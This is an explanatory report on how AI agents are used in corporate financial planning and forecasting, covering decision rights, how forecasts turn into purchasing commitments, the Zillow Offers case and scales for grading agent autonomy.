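# AI agents in corporate financial planning and forecasting: what they may recommend, what they may decide, and who approves the difference

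## Corporate forecasting, AI agents and decision rights

Financial planning and analysis (FP&A) is the finance team that prepares a company's budgets, forecasts and analysis for management decisions. It estimates what the company will sell and spend, compares those estimates with actual results, and works out what the difference means for the rest of the year. Companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, systems that can collect the data, run the forecast, draft the commentary and propose a change to the plan with little prompting. Finance departments have used software for calculations for decades, but an agent can also take some of the steps from a result to a decision. Forecasts inform decisions about hiring, stock, borrowing and what to tell shareholders, and a specific person is responsible for each of these decisions.

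### Five numbers that look alike

An imaginary manufacturer is a few months into its year. Its planners expect revenue of $96 million, which is the forecast. Its chief executive wants $105 million, which is the target. The budget, which the board approved last autumn, allows managers to spend up to $88 million. The planners have also calculated that revenue would fall to $84 million if the largest customer left in June. This is a scenario, a set of assumptions and the financial results that follow from them, whether or not anyone expects it to happen. Because outside investors hold its shares, the company has also told the market to expect revenue between $93 million and $98 million. This is guidance (earnings guidance, when the figure is profit), a public statement that the company's top executives answer for and cannot revise without announcing the change.

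OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of a forecasting textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, separates three of these ideas. Forecasting means predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows. Goals are what the company would like to happen. Planning means working out which actions would bring the forecast up to the goals. The manufacturer's missing $9 million is therefore a planning problem, and someone has to choose whether to hire salespeople, raise prices or lower the target.

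Now suppose someone enters 105 in the forecast instead. Purchasing orders materials for $105 million of sales, treasury counts on the cash, and the company builds stock for customers its own planners do not expect. Nobody approved that choice, and nobody will be able to trace who made it. OTexts' *Key principles* notes that management may want to stock more than the forecast because spare goods cost less than lost sales. That can be a good decision, but it belongs in the supply plan, where its owner is visible. Forecasts can also be distorted downwards, because when a forecast doubles as a target, the people judged against it have a reason to set it low.

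Automation makes it easier for a spending forecast to be treated as permission to spend. FP&Trends Group's *How AI Is Transforming FP&A* (2025), a research paper sponsored by the accounting and consulting firm EY, describes teams that use AI to fill in 70 to 80% of a budget's values from past trends, market data and live forecasts. This saves analysts a lot of typing, but the AI's estimates become the approved budget by default unless a person reviews the important lines and approves them.

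### A month in the life of a rolling forecast

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 332 finance professionals in 54 countries and found that the average budgeting cycle takes nearly nine weeks, which has not changed in three years. Many companies therefore also keep a rolling forecast, which they update regularly so that it always covers the same length of time. For example, a forecast made in March runs to the following March, and one made in April runs to the following April. According to BriefGlance's *Scenario Planning Drives Finance Agility, Exposes Tech Investment Paradox*, a summary of the AFP survey, 43% of organisations use one. FP&A Trends (2025) found that 46% of teams forecast monthly, but a monthly forecast is not a rolling one if it always stops at the end of December.

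At the imaginary manufacturer, the cycle starts when the accountants close the books for the month and the planners receive actual results. Sales managers send in the orders they expect, factory managers send their costs and capacity, and the personnel department sends its hiring plans. FP&A combines these, compares them with a statistical projection, and goes back with questions, such as why the northern region expects its best quarter ever when its order book is thin. Division heads then confirm their own figures, the chief financial officer accepts the combined forecast, and the executive committee uses it to decide whether to change any spending. The board sees a summary and votes only if management wants to change the budget itself. Real companies vary a good deal, including in whether anyone formally approves the forecast.

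*Closing the AI Readiness Gap in 2026* (Rudakova, 2026) reports that planning teams spend 47% of their time collecting and validating data and 32% on insight and action. The figures come from the 2026 FP&A Trends Survey, an annual poll of planning professionals. Agents are an obvious candidate for the data collection and validation.

Questioning the inputs is harder to hand over to an agent, because the people who supply them have interests of their own. Hyndman evaluated how Australia forecasts the cost of its subsidised medicines, a government budget of more than A$7 billion a year. Drug companies that want a medicine on the list must submit forecasts of patient numbers and market share. A sub-committee examines their figures twice, and for some medicines reviewers compare the forecast with the outcome 12 and 24 months later. Forecasts of the cost of policy changes, by contrast, often relied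 on one person's work, with little documentation and usually no formal review. According to OTexts, the recommendation was that at least two people from different parts of the organisation make each forecast, and that a committee review it a year later.

Finance people disagree about who owns the final forecast. FP&A Trends Group (2026), in a paper on planning teams written with EY, argues that once a system can act without explicit approval, responsibility moves to the person who set its limits. Nick Arzenton, a divisional finance director at Orange Business, objects in the same paper that the managers who run the business must own the forecast even if an AI model produced it. A company could accept both views by making one person responsible for how the agent works and another for the forecast it produces. It would have to name both people, but neither is named in the monthly cycle described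 above.

### What makes a system an agent

A statistical forecasting model uses past figures to predict future ones. An analyst runs it and decides what to do with the output, but the model can still influence the final forecast. A Microsoft finance chief for Thailand and Vietnam told FP&A Trends Group that the company's machine-learning forecast worked so well that it became the benchmark, which the team then adjusted using other information it had. A chatbot responds in text to questions asked in ordinary language. An agent works towards a goal over several steps and can act on other systems along the way.

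There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the definitions in circulation. Inria Chile (2026), a research centre, found two features common to the definitions it reviewed: agents have a degree of autonomy in pursuing a goal, and they work together and connect with their environment. For a finance department, the main concern is the connection with the environment. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in guidance published in January 2026, distinguished agents from earlier AI by their ability to update databases and initiate transactions, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026).

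A statistical model, a chatbot and a forecasting agent would each be used differently if the manufacturer's April revenue came in 4% under forecast. With a statistical model, an analyst loads the April figures and gets a lower number for the year. With a chatbot, the analyst can also ask for a paragraph of possible reasons. A forecasting agent with a standing instruction to keep the forecast current retrieves the April results itself, traces the shortfall to one region, reruns the model, compares several responses and drafts a proposal to cut third-quarter advertising by $2 million. If it has permission to change data in the planning system, which is called write-back, it can also enter the cut, turning the draft into a change to the company's plan. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may start or finish without a person, and several rival scales exist for grading it.

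### Who may decide

A decision right is the recognised authority to commit the company to a choice. Larger companies record these rights in a delegation of authority, a document that lists who may approve what, up to which amount. The manufacturer's document might let a department head sign contracts of up to $50,000 and a division head up to $1 million. The chief financial officer's limit might be $5 million, both for contracts and for changes within the budget, with anything larger going to the board. Authority comes with the post, and a manager who exceeds it has broken a rule even if the purchase was sensible.

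An agent fits badly into such a document because it holds no post, so its actions must rest on the authority of someone who does. FP&A Trends Group therefore wants a named individual behind every agent's powers. One multinational, which the paper does not identify, treats its agents as if they were delegated officers or employees rather than tools, but the paper gives no results from this approach. These documents were also developed for commitments such as contracts, hires and loans, so they may not cover a change to a forecast assumption. Yet if the purchasing system orders materials according to the forecast, anyone who can change the assumption can change the orders, and no signature limit applies.

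A delegation of authority gives the final approver and says little about everyone else who shapes the choice. For that, many companies use a scheme from the consultancy Bain called RAPID, which its partners Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko set out in the January 2006 issue of Harvard Business Review. The letters stand for recommend, agree, perform, input and decide, which is not the order in which things happen. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* explains the roles as follows:

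- **Recommend:** make a proposal or offer alternatives.
- **Input:** supply relevant facts. The recommender should take them into account but need not follow them.
- **Agree:** hold a veto. Few people should have one, and anyone who uses it must offer an alternative or take the dispute to the decider.
- **Decide:** bring the matter to a close and commit the organisation to action. One person holds this role.
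- **Perform:** carry the decision out.

Bain's evidence for RAPID consists largely of client stories, but they show the problem it addresses. When Bain & Company asked who decided on the standard features and colours of a new model at one carmaker, marketing and product development each claimed the decision, but in practice neither had the authority. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes the usual output of such schemes as static, neglected spreadsheets, so filling in a RAPID chart does not by itself settle who will make later decisions.

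For the $2 million advertising cut, the agent recommends, regional sales managers give input, and the head of the division whose product launch depends on the campaign may have to agree. The chief financial officer decides, and the marketing department performs the decision by cancelling the bookings. The central question about agents in planning is what keeps the deciding role with a person when an agent holds the recommending role.

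Naming the chief financial officer (CFO) as the decision-maker does not ensure that the CFO decides. The agent chooses which data to retrieve, so it controls much of the input, and with write-back access it also carries out the decision. The CFO only clicks to approve, and does not even do that if the software treats 24 hours of silence as consent. FP&A Trends Group makes the general point that a control is no longer real when the human in the loop cannot genuinely intervene. A company therefore has to set a recommend-versus-decide boundary, which separates the actions an agent may only propose from those it may complete without a person's approval. It then has to enforce that boundary in the software and make sure the approver has time in the working day to review what the agent proposes.

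### How many companies use agents for this

Surveys give very different figures for AI use in finance, mostly because they count different things. Protiviti's *Synchronize* (2026) found that 77% of finance organisations use AI and that 76% of those users apply it to forecasting, or about 59% of all respondents. Only 14% of all respondents use AI under a defined strategy, down from 27% a year earlier. The question covered all kinds of AI, including generative and agentic, so the figures don't show how many organisations use agents.

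The 2026 FP&A Trends Survey points to much lower use. In *The Readiness Gap*, Chatterjee (2026) reports that 21% of planning teams use generative AI and 12% use machine learning in their forecasts. Budgeting and planning managers make up only 3% of Protiviti's sample, and a chief financial officer may well count the AI features built into everyday office software as AI use. The people who prepare the forecast probably know better how much AI goes into it. Few of them seem to have agents yet. Rudakova reports that 15% expect to use them within six months and 51% at some point.

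FP&A Trends Group also ran two polls on LinkedIn, in which 21% of respondents said they actively use AI, another 52% said they are experimenting with it, and 74% called agents crucial or essential to the future of FP&A. The group does not say which poll had which number of respondents, and people who answer a LinkedIn poll about AI are not a representative sample. The polls are decent evidence that people are interested in AI, but they don't reliably show how many use it. Vena, which sells planning software, reports that 34% of finance leaders have "fully integrated" agents across FP&A, a strong claim given the 12% of teams that use machine learning in their forecasts. Vena's *The 2026 FP&A Impact Report* describes the sample behind the 34% figure.

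The 2027 edition of Deloitte's *Finance Trends* measured willingness to use autonomous agents rather than actual use. Of the finance leaders surveyed, 77% are comfortable with agents going beyond recommendations to some form of autonomous decision-making, but only 14% are comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. And 42% say they want to do more with agents than they can now, because they need stronger controls before scaling up.

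| Survey | When | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protiviti | Second quarter of 2026 | 902 finance executives and managers worldwide | Protiviti, a consultancy that advises finance departments |
| Deloitte | Spring 2026 | 1,434 finance chiefs and their direct deputies in 26 countries, at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Deloitte, which also sells such advice |
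| FP&A Trends Survey, via Chatterjee | Results published July 2026 | 475 finance professionals | FP&A Trends Group; sponsor OneStream, a planning software vendor |
| LinkedIn polls, FP&A Trends Group | March and April 2026 | 166 and 320 self-selected respondents | FP&A Trends Group, for its paper with EY |
| Vena | October 2025 | 431 finance professionals | Vena, a planning software vendor, with the research firm Benchmarkit |

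## How a forecasting agent works and where its output becomes a commitment

Few planning teams run agents yet, so most accounts of how they work come from firms that sell or install them. Bain describes a chain of four agents: one collects and cleans the data, another selects a forecasting model, a third generates the output, and a fourth raises alerts or proposes moving money between budgets. Where the chain ends matters most for decision rights. A person still has to act on output that only appears on a screen, but if the output goes straight into the purchasing system, the company may order steel before anyone has read the forecast.

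A hypothetical publicly traded manufacturer of industrial pumps, much larger than the one with the $96 million forecast, has revenue of $800 million a year (about $200 million a quarter). Its agent updates two forecasts. Every Monday it updates a cash forecast, which covers the money coming in and going out over the next 13 weeks. It also updates a rolling forecast of revenue, costs and profit for the next six quarters after each month's close and whenever orders move sharply.

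In April the company announces a price rise for 1 July. A distributor responds by ordering $6 million of pumps that it would normally have ordered in July. It is buying early to get the old price and has no more customers than before.

### From an early order to a published forecast

The agent starts work on a schedule or when a figure moves. Board, a vendor of planning software, suggests refreshing scenarios when volume, price, cost of goods, exchange rates or working capital (the cash tied up in stock and unpaid invoices) change. The pump maker refreshes its rolling forecast if a quarter's orders move more than 2% away from it. The distributor's $6 million is 3% of a quarter's revenue, so the refresh begins. If the threshold is too low, managers get a new forecast every few days and stop reading them. If it is too high, a real fall in demand goes unnoticed until the end of the month. Even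 a well-chosen threshold is based only on the size of a change, not its cause.

Next the agent pulls orders, invoices, stock levels, payroll and bank balances from separate systems into one consistent table. This can be a large job. According to Bain, the power management company Eaton had to connect more than 72 enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which record orders, stock and payments, to combine its operating data. Data feeds can also stop, two systems can count the same order, or a subsidiary can report in the wrong currency. In a workflow from the consultancy BCG's slide report *Applying Agentic AI in the Finance function for transformative impact* (2026), the agent flags gaps in the data and an analyst helps to resolve them. That catches missing figures, but it would not flag the distributor's order, which is complete and correct. The order system has no field for the reason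 behind the order, which is in a salesperson's email.

A model then turns the table into a forecast. The model may be statistical, or it may be driver-based, which means it calculates results from the quantities that cause them, such as revenue from units and price. The pump maker's model treats the extra orders as 3% growth in units and adds $6 million to each of the six quarters, or $36 million in all. The total should be zero, because the second quarter gains $6 million and the third loses it. BCG describes an agent that takes last week's results and automatically updates every figure that depends on them, which saves a lot of work when the input is right. Here, such an update also raises materials, freight, sales commissions and cash receipts. A consistency check finds nothing wrong because all the figures agree with each other.

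The agent produces scenarios from this base. In one of BCG's examples, a competitor cuts its price by 15%, and the agent returns a range of revenue outcomes with their probabilities. Another example combines a two-point rise in interest rates with a 2% fall in national output. The pump maker's agent offers growth of 1%, 3% and 5%, and none of these scenarios allows for an early order. Even a manager who picks the lowest is planning for growth that isn't coming, so the agent's choice of scenarios has already shaped the decision.

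The agent also drafts an explanation. The pump maker's commentary reports strong distributor demand, which is true of April but wrong about the rest of the year. BCG gives a sample answer in which revenue is 8.2% below plan, with 6.1 percentage points due to volume, 2.4 due to product mix and nothing due to price. Those parts add up to 8.5, and although a small gain elsewhere may explain the difference, the answer doesn't mention one. It also links the fall in volume to a competitor's promotion that began at the time and recommends a retention offer in the same region, although the link is only a correlation. BCG puts the response time at under 30 seconds, against two to three days for traditional analysis, and few people who get an answer that fast in a meeting will add up the parts.

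The forecast is a draft until it is published, when it becomes the official figure that other departments and systems use. The most common failure is publishing a draft that no one has questioned. In BCG's workflow, an analyst challenges the key assumptions and signs off before the agent publishes. An analyst who phoned the sales team at that stage would hear about the price rise. The pump maker, however, lets its agent publish changes under 5% without a sign-off, because reviewing small updates never seemed worth the time.

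Publication and write-back are separate permissions, though a company can easily grant both at once. An agent with write-back permission can overwrite a planner's manual correction or put a figure in the wrong quarter, and at the next refresh it may use its own estimate as an input. BCG recommends guardrails that stop AI from overwriting source data or critical logic. BCG (2026), a separate paper on applications that staff build with AI coding tools, advises using them for analysis and exploration but not letting them touch financial systems. It also warns that unofficial code is hard to see until something breaks.

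### Where the forecast starts to spend money

The pump maker has still not bought anything. But four other systems receive the published forecasts, and each applies its own rule to them.

| System | What it does automatically | What the company has committed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Orders extra steel and motors for the third quarter, at 40 cents per dollar of forecast revenue | $2.4 million to suppliers |
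| Staffing | Books 15 temporary workers through an agency | About $200,000 a quarter |
| Treasury | Moves cash that the weekly forecast shows as spare into a three-month deposit | $5 million that it cannot use until July |
| Customer credit | Raises the distributor's limit in line with its forecast purchases | Up to $4 million more in unpaid invoices |

The rolling forecast also goes to the chief financial officer, who compares it with the company's guidance to investors. A person does have to decide whether to change the guidance, but by then the purchase orders have already gone out.

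In July the distributor orders nothing. Third-quarter revenue is $194 million against a forecast of $206 million, and the factory holds $4.8 million of materials it does not need that quarter. It is hard to say who decided to buy them. The agent only produced a forecast, and the purchasing system followed a rule that the head of purchasing set years ago, when the forecast came out monthly and the chief financial officer accepted it first. That acceptance served as an unwritten approval for everything that relied on the forecast, and it ended when the agent began publishing on its own.

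An agent that cannot buy anything can therefore still commit the company. To find where recommendations become decisions, the pump maker has to look beyond the agent's permissions and list every system that uses its output and what each one does next.

### When the agent follows its rules but lacks context

The early order misled the agent about demand. An agent can also do damage when it reads its data correctly and applies its rules as written. Iscan's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives two hypothetical examples, written from the position of a finance director at Infinitas Learning.

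In one example, an agent that manages working capital tightens a mid-sized customer's credit terms because the customer keeps paying late. The account manager knows that the customer is in the middle of renewing a contract worth three times the unpaid amount, but the agent doesn't have this information. At the pump maker, that could put a $1.2 million renewal at risk to protect $400,000 of invoices. Requiring approval would help only if the request reached someone who knew about the renewal. A credit controller would see the same late payments as the agent and would probably approve.

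In the other example, an agent writes the commentary for a board report and sends it to the chief executive in advance. The company is about to complete its purchase of a regional competitor. The figures already include the acquisition, but nobody has yet entered the off-balance-sheet financing that goes with it. The agent therefore warns of a sharp fall in liquidity, the cash the company can readily use, and the chief executive immediately calls the executive team and board members. A ban on write-back would not have prevented the alarm, because the agent moved no money and changed no data, but a treasurer might have prevented it by reading the draft first. Iscan says such an error damages trust in both the people and the system, which can be very hard to repair.

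In both cases, someone in the company had the missing information. Giving the agent more data might fix the board report, since the financing will eventually appear in a system, but a renewal conversation may never be recorded.

### What companies report from real deployments

*The Agentic Leadership Playbook* (Tucker, 2026), published by BCG, describes a finance chief who used agents to automate a large part of the department's work in nine months. The article's summary gives the share as over 90% of FP&A work, but the interview gives it as 90% of "business intelligence work", with the head of FP&A still in the loop. Business intelligence means reporting and analysing results, and BCG's slide report lists it separately from planning, budgeting and forecasting. The narrower claim is much more plausible, but outsiders can't check either version because BCG is reporting on its own deployment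 and does not name the client.

The slide report has more detail on another unnamed client, a technology company in the global Fortune 50. BCG reports that the company cut the time spent on reporting by more than 90%, made its forecasts more than 25% more accurate, and reduced the staff capacity that finance needs by more than 15%. BCG does not give the original forecast error or say how it measured the improvement. Analysts guide the agent through gaps in the data, sign off on its findings and approve the actions it suggests. BCG calls the last stage, in which the agent monitors results in real time and proposes responses, an "evolving capability".

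The same company has a second agent that manages cash, and BCG reports that it "executed actions" to earn extra interest. One finance department can therefore have an agent that waits for an analyst and another that moves money. BCG does not say how much the cash agent could move or whether anyone approved the transfers, which is what another company would most need to know before copying it. BCG does give a limit for the invoice process planned at a different client, where AI would approve routine invoices and a person would approve any over $25,000.

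Bain reports that forecasting agents in Microsoft's finance department have replaced spreadsheet modelling with a machine-learning platform that needs no programming. It says other agents there draft explanations for executives and match financial records, which has cut the matching from hours to minutes. Microsoft sells the office software in which these agents run, so it has a commercial interest in the story. All the tasks Bain lists produce information, and none commits money. Bain's promise that "budgets adjust automatically" comes from its description of FinRobot, an open-source platform launched in June 2025, and Bain does not name a company where this has happened.

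Some of the gains also do not require an agent. Bain describes a consumer products company that used traditional machine learning to cut the time needed to prepare its revenue forecast from two weeks to two hours, with accuracy above 97%. These accounts are reasonable evidence that automation makes reporting and forecasting faster, but poor evidence that agents make better decisions, because they include no information on mistakes or rejected recommendations and no comparison with similar teams that did not use agents. In a paper with the software company SAP, BCG itself notes that nearly 90% of chief executives expect a measurable return from agents, but relatively few organisations can point to consistent results.

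### Zillow Offers

The published deployments include no failures, so the best one to study comes from an older system. Zillow Offers, which closed in 2021, turned price forecasts directly into offers to buy houses. It used earlier machine-learning models rather than agents, and it forecast house prices rather than a company's results. But it shows in unusual detail how an estimate becomes a commitment and what can happen to the people who check the estimate.

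Zillow runs property websites in the United States and used to earn most of its money from advertising and referral fees. In April 2018 it announced that it would also buy homes for cash, repair them and resell them. Richard Barton, who returned as chief executive in February 2019, set targets of $20 billion in revenue within five years and 5,000 homes a month.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022), issued in a lawsuit by investors, when a homeowner asked Zillow for an offer, a pricing expert originally adjusted the Zestimate, the company's automated estimate of the home's value. Computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow made its initial offer. In February 2021, the company began using the Zestimate as the initial cash offer in some markets, without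 the pricing expert. By June, about 900,000 homes in 23 markets were eligible. Zillow still inspected each home after the seller accepted and deducted the cost of repairs.

What happened next is in dispute. In the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which relies on press reports and unnamed former employees, the investors allege that Zillow's models underestimated how fast house prices were rising in early 2021, so its offers were too low. Zillow made more than planned on each home but bought too few, and it fell behind its rival Opendoor. To catch up, they say, managers started Project Ketchup. They left the pricing algorithm unchanged but had the software add an amount, known as an overlay, to the price the algorithm and the analysts had reached. One former employee estimated that by July the overlays had raised offers by 7 to 8% on average.

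Another former employee, who calculated offers in a spreadsheet, described how analysts lost control over offers. He said the spreadsheet included an amount added to his price that he could not change, though he could change other values. He once priced a home at $800,000 and saw $75,000 added to it. The additions affected about a tenth of offers at first and, by his account, 90% by September. Analysts complained in an internal chat channel, but the machine-learning team insisted that the system was working correctly. Whenever he reviewed a home that had failed to sell, he concluded that it would have sold at his price. He had an interest in defending his valuations, since Zillow judged him partly on their accuracy, but his complaint about the fixed value is specific enough for a court to test.

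Zillow's purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021 to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. The complaint also alleges that Zillow cut what it paid for repairs, contractors turned down the work, and unsold homes piled up while the company paid to hold them.

On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company blamed a labour shortage, then tried to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. It also reports that, one day after news of the attempted sale broke, Zillow announced it would close the business and cut its workforce by a quarter. Fortune (2022) put the layoffs at 2,000 people. Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it then expected to sell them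 for (Zillow Group, 2021). The division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter and, as Zillow Group later reported, $881 million over the whole year.

Those losses come from the company's own accounts, but no court has decided whether the investors are right about what caused them. In December 2022 the District Court let most of the case go ahead, and at that stage a judge must accept the allegations as true. Zillow admitted that it had not relied solely on algorithms to set prices, but argued that the overlays were no different from any other adjustment to its pricing models. In September 2025 an appeals court let the investors sue as a group, without deciding whether Zillow had misled them; the ruling is in the *Appendix* (2026) to Zillow's petition to the US Supreme Court. A judge has set the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

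When Zillow closed the business, Barton blamed forecast error, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The investors blame managers who overruled the forecast. Rough arithmetic suggests that both mattered. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made nearly 6% on each home it sold, when it aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. Raising offers by 7 to 8% would have turned that profit into a loss of 1 to 2%. But the $304 million write-down was about $31,000 for every home Zillow bought in the third quarter, or close to 8% of $400,000, the average home price in the planned bulk sale. These figures cover different homes and different costs, so the comparison is not conclusive. Still, the overlays alone look too small to explain the loss, and resale prices probably also fell short of what Zillow expected.

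Loss of human control is a separate problem from forecast error, and Zillow's senior managers seem to have kept control. If the former employees are right, managers chose to pay more and the software applied that choice to thousands of homes. The analysts lost control because, although they still priced each home, they could no longer stop an offer they thought was too high. A target for the number of purchases had also influenced the price, much as a sales target can influence a revenue forecast.

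The analyst with the spreadsheet believed that the added amounts were the machine-learning team's estimate of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, though he could give no specific basis for this. If he was right, they were a forecast, and he could have challenged them with evidence about the local market. If they were there to win more purchases, his evidence about the home's value was irrelevant, and he would have had to argue with whoever had set the target.

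## Scales for describing an agent's autonomy

The pump maker never decided how independent its forecasting agent should be. It chose a 2% trigger for refreshing the forecast and a 5% limit for publishing without a sign-off, and together those settings allowed an early order to lead to $2.4 million in purchases of steel and motors. An autonomy scale describes what an agent may do at each level and what people still have to do, so a committee can approve a level in advance.

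Engineers have used autonomy scales since the 1970s. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents companies build in-house, traces them to ten levels that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Scales for AI agents have since multiplied, and they use labels inconsistently. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one scale in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and another in which the user is a consultant at level 3. When a vendor advertises a "level 3 agent", the label means little unless the buyer knows which scale the vendor used.

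### Five levels based on who starts the work

The scale written for planning teams comes from the May 2026 paper that FP&A Trends Group produced with EY, its sponsor. It grades planning work mainly by who starts it. Coveney and Melnychuk (2026), who also co-wrote the EY paper, had already argued for this approach in *Five Visionary Trends Redefining FP&A*, sponsored by the software vendor Board. In their view, systems are taking over the job of starting an analysis, while people still own the decisions and answer for the results. The table applies the five levels to the distributor's $6 million order.

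| Level | Who starts the work | April at the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human initiation | A person starts every task by hand | An analyst notices the order, loads the data and reruns the forecast |
| 2. Structured human initiation | People set rules in advance, and the system works only within them | The system refreshes the forecast after the monthly close, on the analyst's timetable, and ignores the order until then |
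| 3. System-assisted initiation | The system flags something unusual, and a person decides what to do | The analyst gets an alert that orders are 3% above forecast, and phones the sales team before rerunning anything |
| 4. Supervised system initiation | The system starts defined tasks when a signal crosses a threshold, and people set the limits and handle exceptions | Orders pass the 2% trigger and the agent reruns the forecast. An analyst sees it only if the change is 5% or more |
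| 5. Governed autonomy | The system updates plans and forecasts continuously, and people design its limits and interpret the results | The agent adjusts the forecast with every order, and finance staff review its rules instead of its forecasts |

The pump maker has been running its agent at level 4. But the border between levels 2 and 4 is less clear than the table suggests, because a 2% trigger is also a rule that people set in advance. Two committee members could grade the same agent differently and both find support in the paper's wording.

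According to the paper, the right level depends on what the finance department is for, and a higher level is not inherently better. A centralised department that produces consistent reports for many countries belongs between levels 1 and 3. Only a department designed around continuous, system-led planning can reach level 5, and the paper's examples of where that makes sense include financial technology companies and large delivery networks. Levels can also differ within one company, with a business unit at level 3 or 4 while head office stays at 2.

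### The step from level 3 to level 4

FP&A Trends Group treats the move from level 3 to level 4 as the turning point. Up to level 3, a person has at least noticed an event before the company responds to it. From level 4, the system acts within limits that someone set perhaps months earlier, which, according to the paper, effectively commits the company to the system's conclusions. Finance staff now design the limits and handle exceptions, and the main risk the paper identifies is that their oversight gradually becomes a formality. FP&A Trends Group therefore advises against going beyond level 3 without four guardrails, including a way to undo the system's actions.

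The distributor's order supports part of this argument. At level 3, the alert gives an analyst a reason to phone the sales team, which nobody has at level 4. But the agent's freedom to start work did not cause the steel purchase. If an analyst had started the agent and it had then published without a sign-off, the same false growth would have reached the purchasing system. If the agent had started by itself but waited for approval, someone could have caught the mistake. The paper's level 4 combines the freedom to start work with the authority to commit the company, but a business can grant one without the other. Whether an agent recommends or decides depends on its authority to commit the company.

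Most planning teams are at level 2 or 3, according to the paper. It gives no count, but its estimate fits the surveys, in which few teams use even machine learning in their forecasts. The paper contrasts planning with invoicing and fraud detection, where systems already work at level 4 because the rules are clear and the volumes are high. Feedback is also faster there. A clerk can check an invoice against a purchase order the same day, but the last quarter of the pump maker's rolling forecast can't be checked for 18 months.

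The planning examples closest to level 4 include few figures. Ankit Chopra, a planning director at the software company Neo4j, describes agents that watch cloud computing spending in real time and start to correct waste without waiting for a person. The paper reports "measurable cost savings" but no amount. The task is also narrow, with quick feedback, and is closer to invoicing than to revenue forecasting. Coveney and Melnychuk describe an unnamed manufacturer whose agents read transcripts of competitors' and customers' earnings calls and feed the findings directly into its forecasting models. Forecast accuracy and operating margins reportedly improved within two quarters. Many things affect a manufacturer's margins in six months, and the paper does not explain how anyone separated the agents' effect from other causes.

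### The readiness ceiling and the governance gap

FP&A Trends Group proposes that a company score itself from 1 to 5 on six dimensions of readiness. The lowest score sets the highest level of autonomy the company can safely give its agents. Here is how the pump maker might score itself, using the paper's descriptions.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 4 | Orders, stock and bank balances update in real time |
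| Governance and decision rights | 2 | A document lists who may approve what, but nobody applies it to forecast changes |
| Process discipline | 3 | Staff work on exceptions instead of following a fixed calendar |
| Roles and skills | 3 | Planners advise the divisions and influence their decisions |
| Technology enablement | 4 | The agent can start a forecast when orders cross a threshold |
| Cultural readiness | 3 | Staff see AI as an aid to their own judgement |

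The paper sets the ceiling at the lowest score, 2, rather than the average of about 3.2, because strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Real-time data, for example, does not help much if nobody is responsible for what the agent does with it. The pump maker should therefore lower its agent from level 4 to level 2, or improve its governance before going above level 2.

The second part of the calculation is the governance gap, which is the level at which the company's technology operates, or could operate, minus the level its governance was designed to manage. For the pump maker, the gap is 4 minus 2, or 2. Under the paper's rule, a company with a gap above 1 must close it before giving its agents any more autonomy. Switching off the 2% trigger would not close the gap, because the technology could still work at level 4. Counting what the technology could do makes sense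 as a precaution, since someone could switch the trigger back on in an afternoon.

Suppose the pump maker names an owner for each forecast assumption and enforces the rule. Its governance score rises to 3, the gap falls to 1, and the ceiling rises to 3. The agent may now send alerts, but an analyst has to decide whether to act on them. Getting back to level 4 takes much more work, even though the gap is only 1. The company would have to build its approval rules into the software and also raise its scores for process, skills and culture to 4.

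### How far to trust the scores

The scores are ordinal, so a 4 is higher than a 3, but nobody has measured by how much. Taking the lowest of six scores assumes that a 3 for culture is as limiting as a 3 for data, which is a large assumption. Subtracting one score from another also assumes that every step is the same size, and the paper gives a reason to doubt this when it calls the step from 3 to 4 the turning point. A company with technology at level 4 and governance at 3 crosses that step but still passes, because the gap is only 1. A company with technology at level 3 and governance at 1 has a gap of 2 and fails, even though its system only sends alerts. The ceiling does stop the first company from running its agent at level 4, so the gap should never be the only test.

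The ceiling can also be too strict. The paper gives level 3 data, which the company has combined in one structured store, as the minimum for system-led work to scale reliably. But the lowest-score rule requires a data score of 4, which means real-time updates, before an agent may run at level 4. A company that changes its forecast once a month would have to pay for live data it hardly needs.

The result can also depend on one assessor's judgement. An assessor who gives the pump maker credit for its approval document might score governance at 3, and the rule would no longer block expansion. FP&A Trends Group scores unenforced rules at 2, however well written, and warns that companies overestimate governance more often than any other dimension. Assessors can also score too low. If a company deserves a 3 on all six dimensions, and an assessor has an independent one-in-ten chance of marking each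 a point too low, the chance of at least one wrong 2 is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A single wrong 2 would make the ceiling too low.

The paper draws on surveys, interviews, case studies and committee discussions. It has no data on whether companies with a gap of 2 make more mistakes than companies with a gap of 1, so better assessors would not settle whether 1 is the right limit. The limit is a plausible rule of thumb from an organisation whose sponsor sells advice on redesigning finance departments. The calculation is still useful as a checklist, but the reason beside the pump maker's governance score is more useful to a committee than the 2, because it identifies what to fix.

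### Grading the workflow or the user's role

Iscan assigns each workflow, rather than the whole department, to one of three layers: full autonomy, human-in-the-loop or human-in-command. In common usage, a human in the loop approves an action before it takes effect, and a human in command keeps overall control, including over whether to use the system. The pump maker could let its agent collect data alone, require approval before the agent publishes a forecast, and leave customers' credit terms to the credit manager. Iscan wants finance, legal, IT, operations and internal audit to make these assignments together before deployment and revisit them as the company learns how far to trust the agent.

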